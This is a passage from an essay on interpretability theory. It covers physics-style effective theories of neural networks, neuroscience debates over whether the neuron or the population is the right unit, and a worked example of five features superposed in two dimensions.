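*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) starts with networks whose layers are infinitely wide. Each neuron adds up infinitely many small signals, so the details average out, as they did in the row of random numbers. If we train many such networks from different random starting weights, the functions they compute follow a Gaussian distribution that the theory gives exactly. But training doesn't change how the hidden layers of these networks transform each input, so the theory can't explain learned features.

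To fix this, Roberts and colleagues restore a finite width $n$ through a series of corrections. If $f^*$ is the function that the trained network computes, its distribution is

$$p(f^*) = p^{\{0\}}(f^*) + \frac{p^{\{1\}}(f^*)}{n} + \frac{p^{\{2\}}(f^*)}{n^2} + \dots$$

The first correction to the infinite-width theory is enough for neurons to interact and for layers to learn representations. Corrections build up from layer to layer, so their importance depends on $r = L/n$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. When $r is practically zero, the infinite-width theory is adequate. When $r$ is small but not zero, the theory with the first correction is accurate. When $r$ is much larger than one, networks from different random starts differ so much that no effective description exists. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), Roberts uses the language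 of renormalisation and describes the infinite-width limit as generically an unstable fixed point.

For at least one well-known model the ratio is small. According to *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so

$$r = \frac{96}{12{,}288} = \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.008.$$

If the coefficients in the series are close to one, the first correction is a little under 1% and the second about 0.006%. Other transformers are much narrower for their depth. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that models of images and mathematics did best when their width was about five times their number of layers. At that ratio, $r$ is about 0.2 and the second correction is about 4%.

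In a gas, corrections like these fade as the number of molecules grows, but larger networks need not have a smaller $r$. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) models a language model's loss, its average prediction error, as $c_m/m + c_\ell/\ell$, where $m$ is the width, $\ell$ is the depth, and $c_m$ and $c_\ell$ are constants. For a fixed number of parameters, which is about $12m^2\ell$, the loss is lowest when $m/\ell = c_m/(2c_\ell)$, so the best value of $r$ is the same at every size. The Chinchilla, Pythia and GPT-3 families have shapes close to this prediction. In particle physics, though, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found that the best ratio of width to depth grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. On that trend, $r$ falls by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in parameters.

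A small $r$ doesn't show that the theory applies to GPT-3. Roberts and colleagues work mainly with multilayer perceptrons, and it isn't obvious which width to use for a transformer. Each of GPT-3's attention heads works in 128 dimensions, and using that as the width gives $r = 96/128$, which is not small. In replies to comments on *Renormalization Redux*, its writers say they don't think of AI as in the nearly Gaussian regime, because Gaussian models can capture only correlations in the data.

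More basically, we can use the ratio $r$ to compare whole networks, but not to separate the parts of a single network that matter from those that don't. So even if the expansion were perfectly accurate, it would not show that features or circuits form a level.

### A thermodynamics of feature learning

In *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) looked for slowly varying quantities inside the network. They trained networks by gradient descent with added random noise until the distribution of the weights stopped changing, much as a gas settles into equilibrium. In this state, single neurons fluctuate erratically, but averages over a wide layer are steady.

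The averages they use are called kernels. A kernel is a table with a row and a column for every training example, and each entry measures how similarly a layer responds to two of them. For examples $\mu$ and $\nu$ and a layer of $N$ neurons,

$$Q_{\mu\nu} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \phi(h_{j\mu})\,\phi(h_{j\nu}),$$

where $h_{j\mu}$ is the input to neuron $j$ on example $\mu$, $\phi$ is the activation function and $\sigma^2$ is a constant. A second kernel does the same for the neurons' inputs. Seroussi and colleagues argue that layers affect one another only through these two kernels, and they derive a closed set of equations for them, which they call equations of state, the physicists' name for laws such as $pV = Nk_BT$.

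In an infinitely wide network, training leaves the kernels unchanged. In a finite one, they adapt to the data by an amount that depends on a quantity $\chi$. This quantity is proportional to the training error times $P^2/N$, where $P$ is the number of training examples. Because $P$ is squared, $\chi$ can be large even in a very wide network. A plain expansion in $1/N$ treats $\chi$ and $1/N$ as equally small, and fails when they are not. For one convolutional network (a design that applies the same weights to every patch of an image) trained on 1,600 examples, Seroussi and colleagues calculated that the expansion would need far more than 633 channels, the convolutional equivalent of neurons, to be accurate, while their own equations were accurate with 320.

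They also trained three-layer networks to imitate a "teacher" network with a single neuron in each hidden layer, so they knew what the networks should learn. The first-layer weights varied two to three times as much along the teacher's direction as the infinite-width theory predicts, and by the predicted amount in every other direction. They then trained a small image classifier on 2,048 photographs. The inputs to its neurons were mostly close to Gaussian, except along the leading direction in the first two layers. Greenspan and colleagues review later work on grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen data suddenly jumps. In two toy tasks, the Gaussian description held before the jump, but during it the neurons' inputs followed a mixture of several Gaussians.

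This is probably the closest network theory has come to the thermodynamics of a gas. But the networks were small, and the theory describes the average of many trained networks rather than how any single network works. The kernels are also long descriptions. With 2,048 examples, a single kernel has about 2.1 million distinct entries, roughly as many as there are weights in the two MLP matrices of a layer in the toy transformer described earlier. The description becomes short only if a few patterns account for most of the kernel.

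### Spectra with and without a gap

A kernel is a sum of independent patterns, or modes, each weighted by its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues in order of size form the kernel's spectrum. A gap in the spectrum could let us describe a network by its large-eigenvalue modes without tracking the rest in detail, just as the gap between the energy released in neutron decay (about 0.001 GeV) and the mass of the W boson (about 80 GeV) lets physicists describe the decay without modelling the W boson explicitly.

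If a spectrum has ten modes with weight 1 and 10,000 with weight 0.00001, the small ones add up to about 1% of the total. A researcher willing to lose 10% of the total must keep ten modes, and so must one willing to lose only 1%. The number ten is therefore a property of the system and hardly depends on how much loss the researcher will tolerate.

Now suppose the $k$-th mode has weight $k^{-1.5}$, with no end to the list. The fraction of the total that lies beyond mode $K$ is approximately

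$$\frac{2/\sqrt{K}}{2.61} \approx \frac{0.77}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where 2.61 is the sum of all the weights. About 8% lies beyond the 100th mode and about 0.8% beyond the 10,000th. To lose at most 10%, a researcher must keep about 60 modes, but to lose at most 1% they must keep about 5,900. No cutoff stands out.

In one of their small networks, Seroussi and colleagues found that training produced a gap between the eigenvalues of the hidden-layer kernel's leading 30 modes and those of the other 1,970. The leading modes reflected the teacher's first-layer feature at different positions in the input.

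The available evidence on language models points towards gradual decay. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined three sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 65,000 entries. The eigenvalues of the dictionary's covariance matrix, which shows how the entries are spread over different directions, fell as a power law with exponents between 0.54 and 0.72, much flatter than $k^{-1.5}$. At an exponent of 0.6, the largest tenth of the modes would carry less than 40% of the total. The mean squared activations of the dictionary entries fell faster, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27, and in the tail they dropped more steeply than a power law. The steeper tail might mark a natural end to the list of features, or it might be entries that the autoencoder barely learned to use.

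*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) also models the activations in MLP layers with a power law cut off at the layer's width. It reports a sharp transition near an exponent of 1.2, above which fewer than 10% of directions hold 80% of the variance. The change is more gradual than "sharp" suggests. In a layer with 768 directions, a pure power law puts 80% of the variance in 8% of the directions at an exponent of 1.2, 24% at 1.0 and 44% at 0.8.

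The gap may be missing partly because of the data. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) notes that power-law spectra appear in data on subjects ranging from populations of neurons to proteins. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power-law spectrum for the vectors that represent tokens, assuming that word frequencies follow a power law. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette and Xiao (2026) proved that a layer with random weights and a polynomial activation function preserves the exponent of the data's spectrum, apart from logarithmic factors, if that exponent is greater than 1. So if the data have no gap, an untrained layer of this kind won't create one, and training would have to, as it did for the teacher's feature.

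A network can have a cutoff even without a gap. *Wilsonian Renormalisation of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, reviewed by Greenspan and colleagues, treats learning in the infinite-width limit. Modes whose eigenvalues are far below the ratio of the noise to the number of training examples decouple, because the network has too little data to learn them. They then only change the effective noise level, much as the W boson appears in Fermi's theory only through a constant. But the cutoff depends on the amount of data. If the $k$th eigenvalue is $k^{-1.5}$ and the noise is 1, the cutoff lies near mode 100 for a thousand examples and near mode 10,000 for a million.

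Some physical systems also lack a gap. At a critical point, such as the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, fluctuations occur at every size, yet renormalisation works very well. A system with a gapless spectrum can therefore still have accurate coarse descriptions, but the lack of a gap undermines the claim that one of them is privileged, because the cutoff then depends on how much error someone will accept.

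### The case for scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues think renormalisation can help interpretability even though nobody has identified the right scale. They distinguish two kinds of cutoff. An implicit cutoff is the finest structure the network learned, given its data, design and training. An explicit cutoff is a limit set by the researcher's tool, such as the number of modes it keeps or the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The explicit cutoff should not be finer than the implicit one, though researchers may deliberately make it coarser.

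Their proposed method starts with a set of candidate features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables (quantities the researcher wants to predict), each with an error budget. It should return the effective features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the effects of the discarded directions. Current tools offer no such bound. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations well on average, but an average can hide rare failures, as it can with interchange interventions.

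A simple case shows what the bound requires. Suppose the observable is a weighted sum of activations, $X = \sum_i w_i a_i$, and a disturbance of total length at most $\delta$ affects only the discarded directions. Then $X$ can change by at most

$$\delta\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{discarded}} w_i^2}\,.$$

This expression does not depend on how much the discarded activations usually vary. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 100 contributes as much to the ordinary variation of $X$ as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, so discarding directions because their eigenvalues are small can be a serious mistake. Greenspan and colleagues accept that relevance depends on the observable. In a deep network, the bound would also have to account for later layers amplifying the disturbance.

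They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. The term comes from physics. In a simple theory of a magnet, the magnetisation $m$ minimises $\frac{1}{2}tm^2 + \frac{1}{4}um^4$. Below the critical temperature, $t$ is negative, so $m = \sqrt{-t/u}$. In more than four dimensions, $u$ is irrelevant, but setting it to zero makes the predicted magnetisation infinite.

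Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and they see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that organise theories in physics. The natural scale still has to be found, largely empirically, and they don't expect one canonical scheme to emerge. Even a coarse description may need a great many features. They also concede that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones, and that the bound they think reasonably achievable is probabilistic, which is weaker than the worst-case guarantee in their title. The two main products of this research programme, a toy model of renormalisation and a general tool, do not yet exist.

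A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* imagined having complete chemical data on a tiger, recorded in tiny cubes that someone has shuffled. A theory of averages might describe the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but the commenter asked whether it would ever discover cells and tissues. Trained networks may pose the same problem, since their parts may do quite different jobs. The reply was that physicists already handle something similar in semiconductors. They treat the regular crystal as a background, model the nearest few impurities individually, and average over those farther away. By analogy, a researcher might describe a few circuits in detail and treat the rest of the network as background. The idea is appealing, but the exchange offers no example of anyone doing this for a large network.

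### Interpretation at a given precision

Dmitry Vaintrob, one of Greenspan's co-authors, argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that we can interpret a neural network only at a given precision. At one extreme, a table of which words tend to follow each sequence of two or three words accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained language model and a modern one. Nobody would say the table explains the modern model, since it predicts text worse than even GPT-1, a small model from 2018. At the other extreme, a complete explanation would have to cover all the noise left over from training and every passage the network memorised.

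Vaintrob suggests varying the precision by randomly sampling weights close to those of a trained network, keeping to weights that give a chosen, worse loss. He calls the result a natural degradation. It should lose memorised details first and keep general mechanisms longest, so a researcher could repeat an experiment on increasingly degraded networks and see when the finding disappears. He is not sure that loss is the best measure of precision, and thinks better ones probably exist in many settings. A commenter pointed out that some mechanisms might appear only once a model reaches a critical size, in which case varying the precision smoothly would be misleading.

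His main claim holds up without the dial, and the two imaginary spectra show how it applies to privileged levels. In the spectrum with a gap, one description worked for any tolerance between 1% and 10%, whereas in the power-law spectrum, a tolerance of 1% required about a hundred times as many modes as a tolerance of 10%. The right level of description for a network like the second therefore depends on the precision required.

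### Theories of training and theories of mechanism

Much of the physics in this area concerns how networks learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues, proposes the name "learning mechanics" for an emerging theory of training that would predict coarse statistics, such as how performance improves, from the network's design, its data and its learning rule. Simon and colleagues say that such work favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case, which is nearly the reverse of what Greenspan and colleagues want.

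An effective theory of training could succeed without providing an effective theory of the trained mechanism. For the copying rule, a theory of training might predict how much text a model must be trained on before it starts to copy. A theory of the mechanism would identify the attention heads responsible for copying in one trained model and predict the effect of disabling them. The kernels of Seroussi and colleagues, for example, obey closed equations, but two networks with the same kernels can distribute computation across their neurons differently, so removing a particular neuron may have different effects in each.

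Simon and colleagues see learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability as complementary, with the first as the physics of deep learning and the second as its biology. They also want learning mechanics to cover hidden representations and final weights, which could help with the question of levels. With a theory that predicted when training produces a gap in a network's spectrum, interpretability researchers would know where to look for a natural cutoff and where they would have to choose their own.

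## Is the single neuron or the population of neurons the better unit?

The physicists' methods need a starting set of variables before they can discard any. In a transformer, one could start from the neurons or from directions that each mix many neurons. Neuroscientists have argued over a similar choice for half a century. Some explain behaviour by individual cells and their connections, others by patterns of activity across populations of cells.

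### The neuron doctrine

A neuron in the brain sends out brief electrical impulses, and its firing rate is the number it sends per second. An experimenter can use a fine electrode to record from one neuron while an animal looks at something. Early recordings of this kind gave simple results. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* credits Barlow, a British vision scientist, with identifying neurons in the frog that fire in response to particular visual stimuli. At the end of the 1950s, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that responded to small, dark, moving objects. Around the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded to a bar at one angle and barely responded at others.

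In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow generalised such findings into five "dogmas". The first is that to understand nervous function, one must look at interactions between cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on the organised pattern of those interactions. This is a claim to a privileged level in the strongest sense, since it rules out the levels above and below. The second dogma is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The fourth is that each high-level neuron corresponds to something about as complex as what a word stands for, so if Barlow was right, an experimenter could read a list of active neurons almost like a sentence.

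### Codes spread over a population

The motor cortex, which helps to control movement, fits this picture less well. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others placed around it in three dimensions. They recorded 282 neurons, one at a time, and found that 224 of them followed a simple rule,

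$$d(\mathbf{M}) = b + k\cos\theta,$$

where $d$ is the firing rate during a reach in direction $\mathbf{M}$, $\theta$ is the angle between that reach and the neuron's preferred direction, and $b$ and $k$ are constants for each neuron.

For one of the neurons, $b$ and $k$ were both about 17 impulses per second. It fired at about 35 for a reach in its preferred direction, about 26 for any reach 60 degrees away from it, and hardly at all for the opposite reach. A rate of 26 is therefore compatible with every direction on a cone around the preferred one. None of the neurons was sharply tuned to a single direction, yet monkeys reach accurately.

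To recover the direction, Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each neuron an arrow along its preferred direction $\mathbf{C}_i$, made the arrow as long as the change in the neuron's firing, and added up the arrows:

$$\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{M}) = \sum_{i=1}^{224} \big(d_i(\mathbf{M}) - b_i\big)\,\mathbf{C}_i.$$

A neuron that fires below its baseline contributes an arrow pointing opposite its preferred direction. If the preferred directions are spread evenly, the sideways parts of the arrows cancel and the sum points along $\mathbf{M}$. In the recordings, the true direction generally fell within a 95% confidence cone around this sum. In *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) described the code again, using 475 neurons.

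This result is mostly compatible with Barlow's view, because each neuron still has its own meaning (its preferred direction) and the population only averages out the imprecision of individual neurons.

It is harder to say the same about the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analyzed data from prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember two pictures shown one after the other. In one version of the task, the monkeys then judged whether a second pair matched the first. In the other, they picked the two pictures out of three in the right order. Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations such as a particular picture in a particular version of the task.

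A small example shows why such neurons might be useful. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and a later cell must respond when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ will do, because its values at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ always add up to the same total as its values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the first two cannot both lie above a threshold while the other two lie below it. If a third neuron fires only when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, its activity is $xy$, and the sum

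$$x + y - 2xy$$

gives exactly the right answer. The extra neuron adds a dimension to the population's activity, and with it a distinction that a simple readout can use.

Rigotti and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions by counting how many such two-way distinctions a simple readout could make. The number was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, and this difference disappeared when the analysis left out the nonlinear part of the mixing. So a property of the population was correlated with behaviour, but the experiment did not show that losing dimensions caused the mistakes, since a lapse of attention might have caused both.

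Later recordings suggest that mixing is a matter of degree. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas it compared. In monkeys that compared numbers, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found some pure neurons, which responded only to a number or only to the decision, alongside others that mixed the two. A defender of the population view can treat pure neurons as one end of a continuous range, as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) does in describing the theory. But that reply makes it harder to refute the theory by finding more pure neurons.

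### Rotations in the motor cortex

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, went further and questioned whether motor neurons represent quantities such as direction. They analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. The responses of individual neurons looked complex, often rising and falling more than once during one reach.

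They treated the firing rates of all the neurons as the coordinates of one point, the population's state, and followed the point through time. In suitably chosen planes, it rotated. The simplest equations for a rotation are

$$\dot{x}_1 = -\omega x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \omega x_1,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates in the plane, the dots mean rates of change, and $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. If a neuron's firing rate is a mixture $a x_1 + b x_2$ added to a baseline, it rises and falls with a timing that depends on $a$ and $b$. Many different-looking neurons can therefore follow from one rule. On this account, the monkey's preparation for a reach sets the starting point, and the rotation then runs for about one to one and a half turns.

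In this model, the population is closed in a way that the single neuron is not. The values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine whether a neuron's firing rate is rising or falling. This can't be determined from the neuron's current rate alone, since a neuron firing at an intermediate rate could be doing either.

But other mechanisms also produce rotations. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, with different delays between neural activity and movement, and the simulated population's activity also rotated. They then shuffled each neuron's data between reaches while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The tuning model's rotations did not depend specifically on how activity was matched to reaches, and the dynamical account did better on this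 test. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019) attributes the rotations to neurons reaching peak activity in a consistent order, and *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes them to waves of activity moving across the cortex.

Rotations also appear in populations that are unlikely to produce the movement alone. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports neural activity recorded while monkeys corrected for a push that moved their arms about three centimetres. Rotations appeared in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and limb position. A system that continually reacts to signals from the arm could behave this way. In that case, the population's trajectory summarizes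 what happened well, but its next state depends partly on the arm, so the population by itself is not a closed system.

### Connected cells or trajectories

David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides of this dispute after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections between neurons, and John Hopfield, whose memory network has a provably closed level above its neurons. On the Sherringtonian view, an explanation of thinking should describe particular neurons, what each does to the signals it receives, and which neurons it sends the result to. On the Hopfieldian view, an explanation should describe a space of possible population states and how the brain moves through it.

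Both sides accept that brains contain neurons and populations, but they disagree about what an explanation should mention first. If a ball breaks a window, the ball's speed explains the break, and the throw explains the speed. Barack and Krakauer call the speed a first-level explainer and the throw a second-level one. For a Hopfieldian, changes in the population's activity are the first-level explainer of behaviour, and the connections between neurons are the second-level explainer because they explain those changes.

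In the Sherringtonian account of how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, neurons in one visual area signal the motion, and neurons in another add up those signals until the total reaches a threshold and triggers an eye movement. But many neurons in the second area don't show this build-up individually, while their combined activity does. This favours the population as the better unit, though a Sherringtonian can reply that the connections between the neurons produce this pattern.

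Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view because they think explanations in terms of dedicated cells don't explain how the brain represents complex contents. A wave for help and a wave hello can be the same movement, yet on the Sherringtonian view each needs its own circuit, and the number of circuits soon becomes implausibly large. They also doubt that one neuron for "snow" and another for "white" could amount to the thought that snow is white.

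Sherringtonians can point to features of the brain that trajectories leave out. The brain has dozens of regions with specific pathways between them, which is puzzling if detailed wiring is secondary. Some cells also have very clear responses, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Hopfieldians reply that these cells are a by-product of how the population encodes position. The puzzle of responding to exactly one of two inputs doesn't refute the single-cell view either, since Barack and Krakauer concede that one suitably nonlinear neuron can solve it, and experimenters have observed human cortical neurons doing so in the laboratory.

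One of their arguments seems to me to need more than they give it.

One argument for the Hopfieldian view is that it covers more systems, because any network of neurons can be described as a point moving through a space, whereas some may have no useful description cell by cell. But a description that fits every system doesn't show that the population is the privileged level in any of them. The space also needs few enough dimensions to be useful, and the current values of its variables need to be enough to predict their future values. Hopfield's network provably meets both conditions, but nobody has proved the same for the cortex.

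The dispute was still open in 2023, when speakers including Barack and Krakauer took it up again in the CCN conference session *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*.

### A test on a microprocessor

Nobody knows the right answer for brains in advance, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand at every level, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form components such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these components fetch and carry out instructions one after another. They used an exact simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

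They first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which some games need and others don't, but a careless experimenter might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong. The lesions showed which transistors each game depended on, but not what any transistor did.

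Next they looked for tuning. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently shown. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, much like those of neurons in the visual system, even though none of the five they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The correlation probably arose because the chip did different things at different stages of the game.

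Population methods did somewhat better. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six time-varying patterns, then compared these with 25 signals of known purpose. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but the method did not identify any adders or registers or show how the chip carries out an instruction.

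An engineer would choose a unit such as the adder, a specific group of connected transistors defined by what it computes, rather than the single transistor or the population pattern. Jonas and Kording remark that if one could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy. The same is true in causal abstraction. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering because intervening on the chip did not explain how it worked.

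The test had limits. The simulation covered only the start-up of the games, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data. Jonas and Kording also describe their use of standard methods as naive. Engineers designed the chip in modules, which evolution and gradient descent need not produce. Still, modules should make a system easier to analyse, so the failure is hard to dismiss.

### Which axes a transformer's architecture favours

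*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) extends the dispute to artificial networks. It describes mechanistic interpretability as working upwards from circuits, and representation engineering, which finds and edits directions that represent concepts, as inspired by the Hopfieldian view. The equations of an artificial network also show whether individual coordinates have a special role, which is a kind of evidence that brains do not offer.

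In the residual stream they have none, because the next weights can undo a change of coordinates, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out for the token vectors. If a rotation $R$ turns the stream $h$ into $Rh$, then since $R^{\mathsf T}R$ is the identity,

$$W_1 h = (W_1 R^{\mathsf T})(R h).$$

An MLP that reads the stream through $W_1R^{\mathsf T}$ instead of $W_1$ therefore receives the same input, and the network's function stays the same if we also rotate everything that the components add to the stream. Most transformers normalise the stream before each step, but this need not prevent the change, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length and we can absorb any learned scaling of separate coordinates into the next matrix. So nothing in the function makes the 17th coordinate of the stream a better unit than some mixture of all the coordinates.

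The same trick fails inside the MLP. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating before it and back afterwards generally changes the result. Suppose two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$. ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the layer computes, and with ReLU neither does multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number. Apart from such changes, the layer's computation depends on the neuron axes.

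Training can favour some axes even where the architecture does not. Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it treats a network and its rotated copy differently. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that a few coordinates of the residual stream take unusually large values, which would be very unlikely if training ignored the axes. The paper's experiments suggest that Adam is the cause.

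This can give neurons a special role in the network, but it doesn't guarantee that a neuron stands for anything a person would recognise. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual neurons in image classifiers represent single concepts. They counted how many units matched a visual concept such as a lamp or a dog, then applied a random rotation to the whole layer and counted again. The rotated layer contained the same information and was just as good for classifying images, but far fewer of its axes matched a concept. In those networks, at least, the neuron axes were more meaningful than arbitrary ones.

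### Removing single units

A neuron can respond to dogs even if the network can recognise dogs without it. To test whether the network depends on the neuron, experimenters ablate it, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its average value, and measure how the output changes.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from several image classifiers. They scored each unit for selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responded to one class of image than to the others, and found that the score was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell when they removed the unit. They also found that removing units did more harm to networks trained to memorise random labels than to networks that had learned to generalise.

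This evidence against the single neuron relies on overall accuracy, which can hide damage to particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that removing one unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could badly damage recognition of particular classes, and that a unit's selectivity helped predict this damage. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, for example, a unit whose removal cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

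Ablation also has problems that no choice of score will fix. If either of two neurons can perform a function, removing one has no effect, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If a neuron carries a signal that everything else depends on, removing it breaks everything, as with the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game.

### Neurons in recent language models

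Research on language models in 2025 supported both sides. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), transcoder features did better than neurons on automated tests of how interpretable each unit was. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. It found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. When a model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons corresponded to the separate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

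These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Interpretability tests measure whether a neuron has one clear meaning across all kinds of text, while circuit analysis measures how few neurons account for one behaviour. A neuron that helps to choose plural verbs may also respond to something unrelated in computer code, which would lower its interpretability score without enlarging the circuit. Neurons may therefore be a good unit for explaining a chosen behaviour but a poor one for listing everything a model represents.

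The answer also depends on how engineers train the model, because training can help make single neurons good units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Many of the neurons in the resulting circuits corresponded to recognisable concepts, and so did individual coordinates of the residual stream. That makes sense, because a rotation would mix the few remaining weights and fill in the zeros, so the constraint favours particular axes even in the stream. However, the constraint made the model less capable for its size, and the researchers had difficulty scaling the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

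### What full access changes

Some of the reasons for studying populations in the brain do not apply to artificial networks. A neuroscientist records a few hundred noisy cells out of many millions, so an average over them is more reliable than any single one. Population trajectories also come out much the same whichever cells the electrodes reach. Interpretability researchers can measure every neuron exactly, so they need neither advantage. They can also choose inputs that isolate a single behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in a text, an ability Jonas and Kording wished for.

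The argument from mixed selectivity still holds, because it does not depend on noise or missing data. If a network represents something by a combination of neurons, recording each neuron perfectly will not reveal a single neuron that represents it.

Exact interventions don't settle which unit is better either. The microprocessor study already suggested this, since Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor. Suppose two neurons have activations $(3, 1)$. One researcher switches off the first neuron, leaving $(0, 1)$. Another removes the part of the activation along the direction $(1, 1)$, leaving $(1, -1)$. Both interventions are exact, and both will probably change the output. To compare the two units, each researcher would have to predict the effects of untried interventions using only their own variables, then test whose predictions are more accurate.

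## Do features form a closed level when they share dimensions?

A researcher who describes a network by its feature directions needs to predict what the network will do next from the features' values. That would be fairly easy if every feature had its own dimension. In superposition the directions overlap, so a component that reads one feature also picks up part of the others. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy network is an example small enough to work through completely.

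### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$, then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of learned constants, called biases, that the network adds to the readouts. In an idealised pentagon, the five directions have length 1 and neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. An active feature contributes to another feature's readout in proportion to the cosine of the angle between their directions. This cosine is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for non-neighbours.

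Suppose feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others are 0. The readout is then 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.809 for each of the remaining two. A bias of −0.309 lowers the neighbours' readouts to exactly zero, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Only feature 1 remains, with its readout reduced to 0.691. The bias also removes any feature whose true value is below 0.309.

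Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active and feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive. Feature 2 receives 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618, which the bias reduces to 0.309. Features 1 and 3 each receive only $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$, which the bias pushes below zero. The output therefore shows only feature 2 as active, even though the input contained only features 1 and 3.

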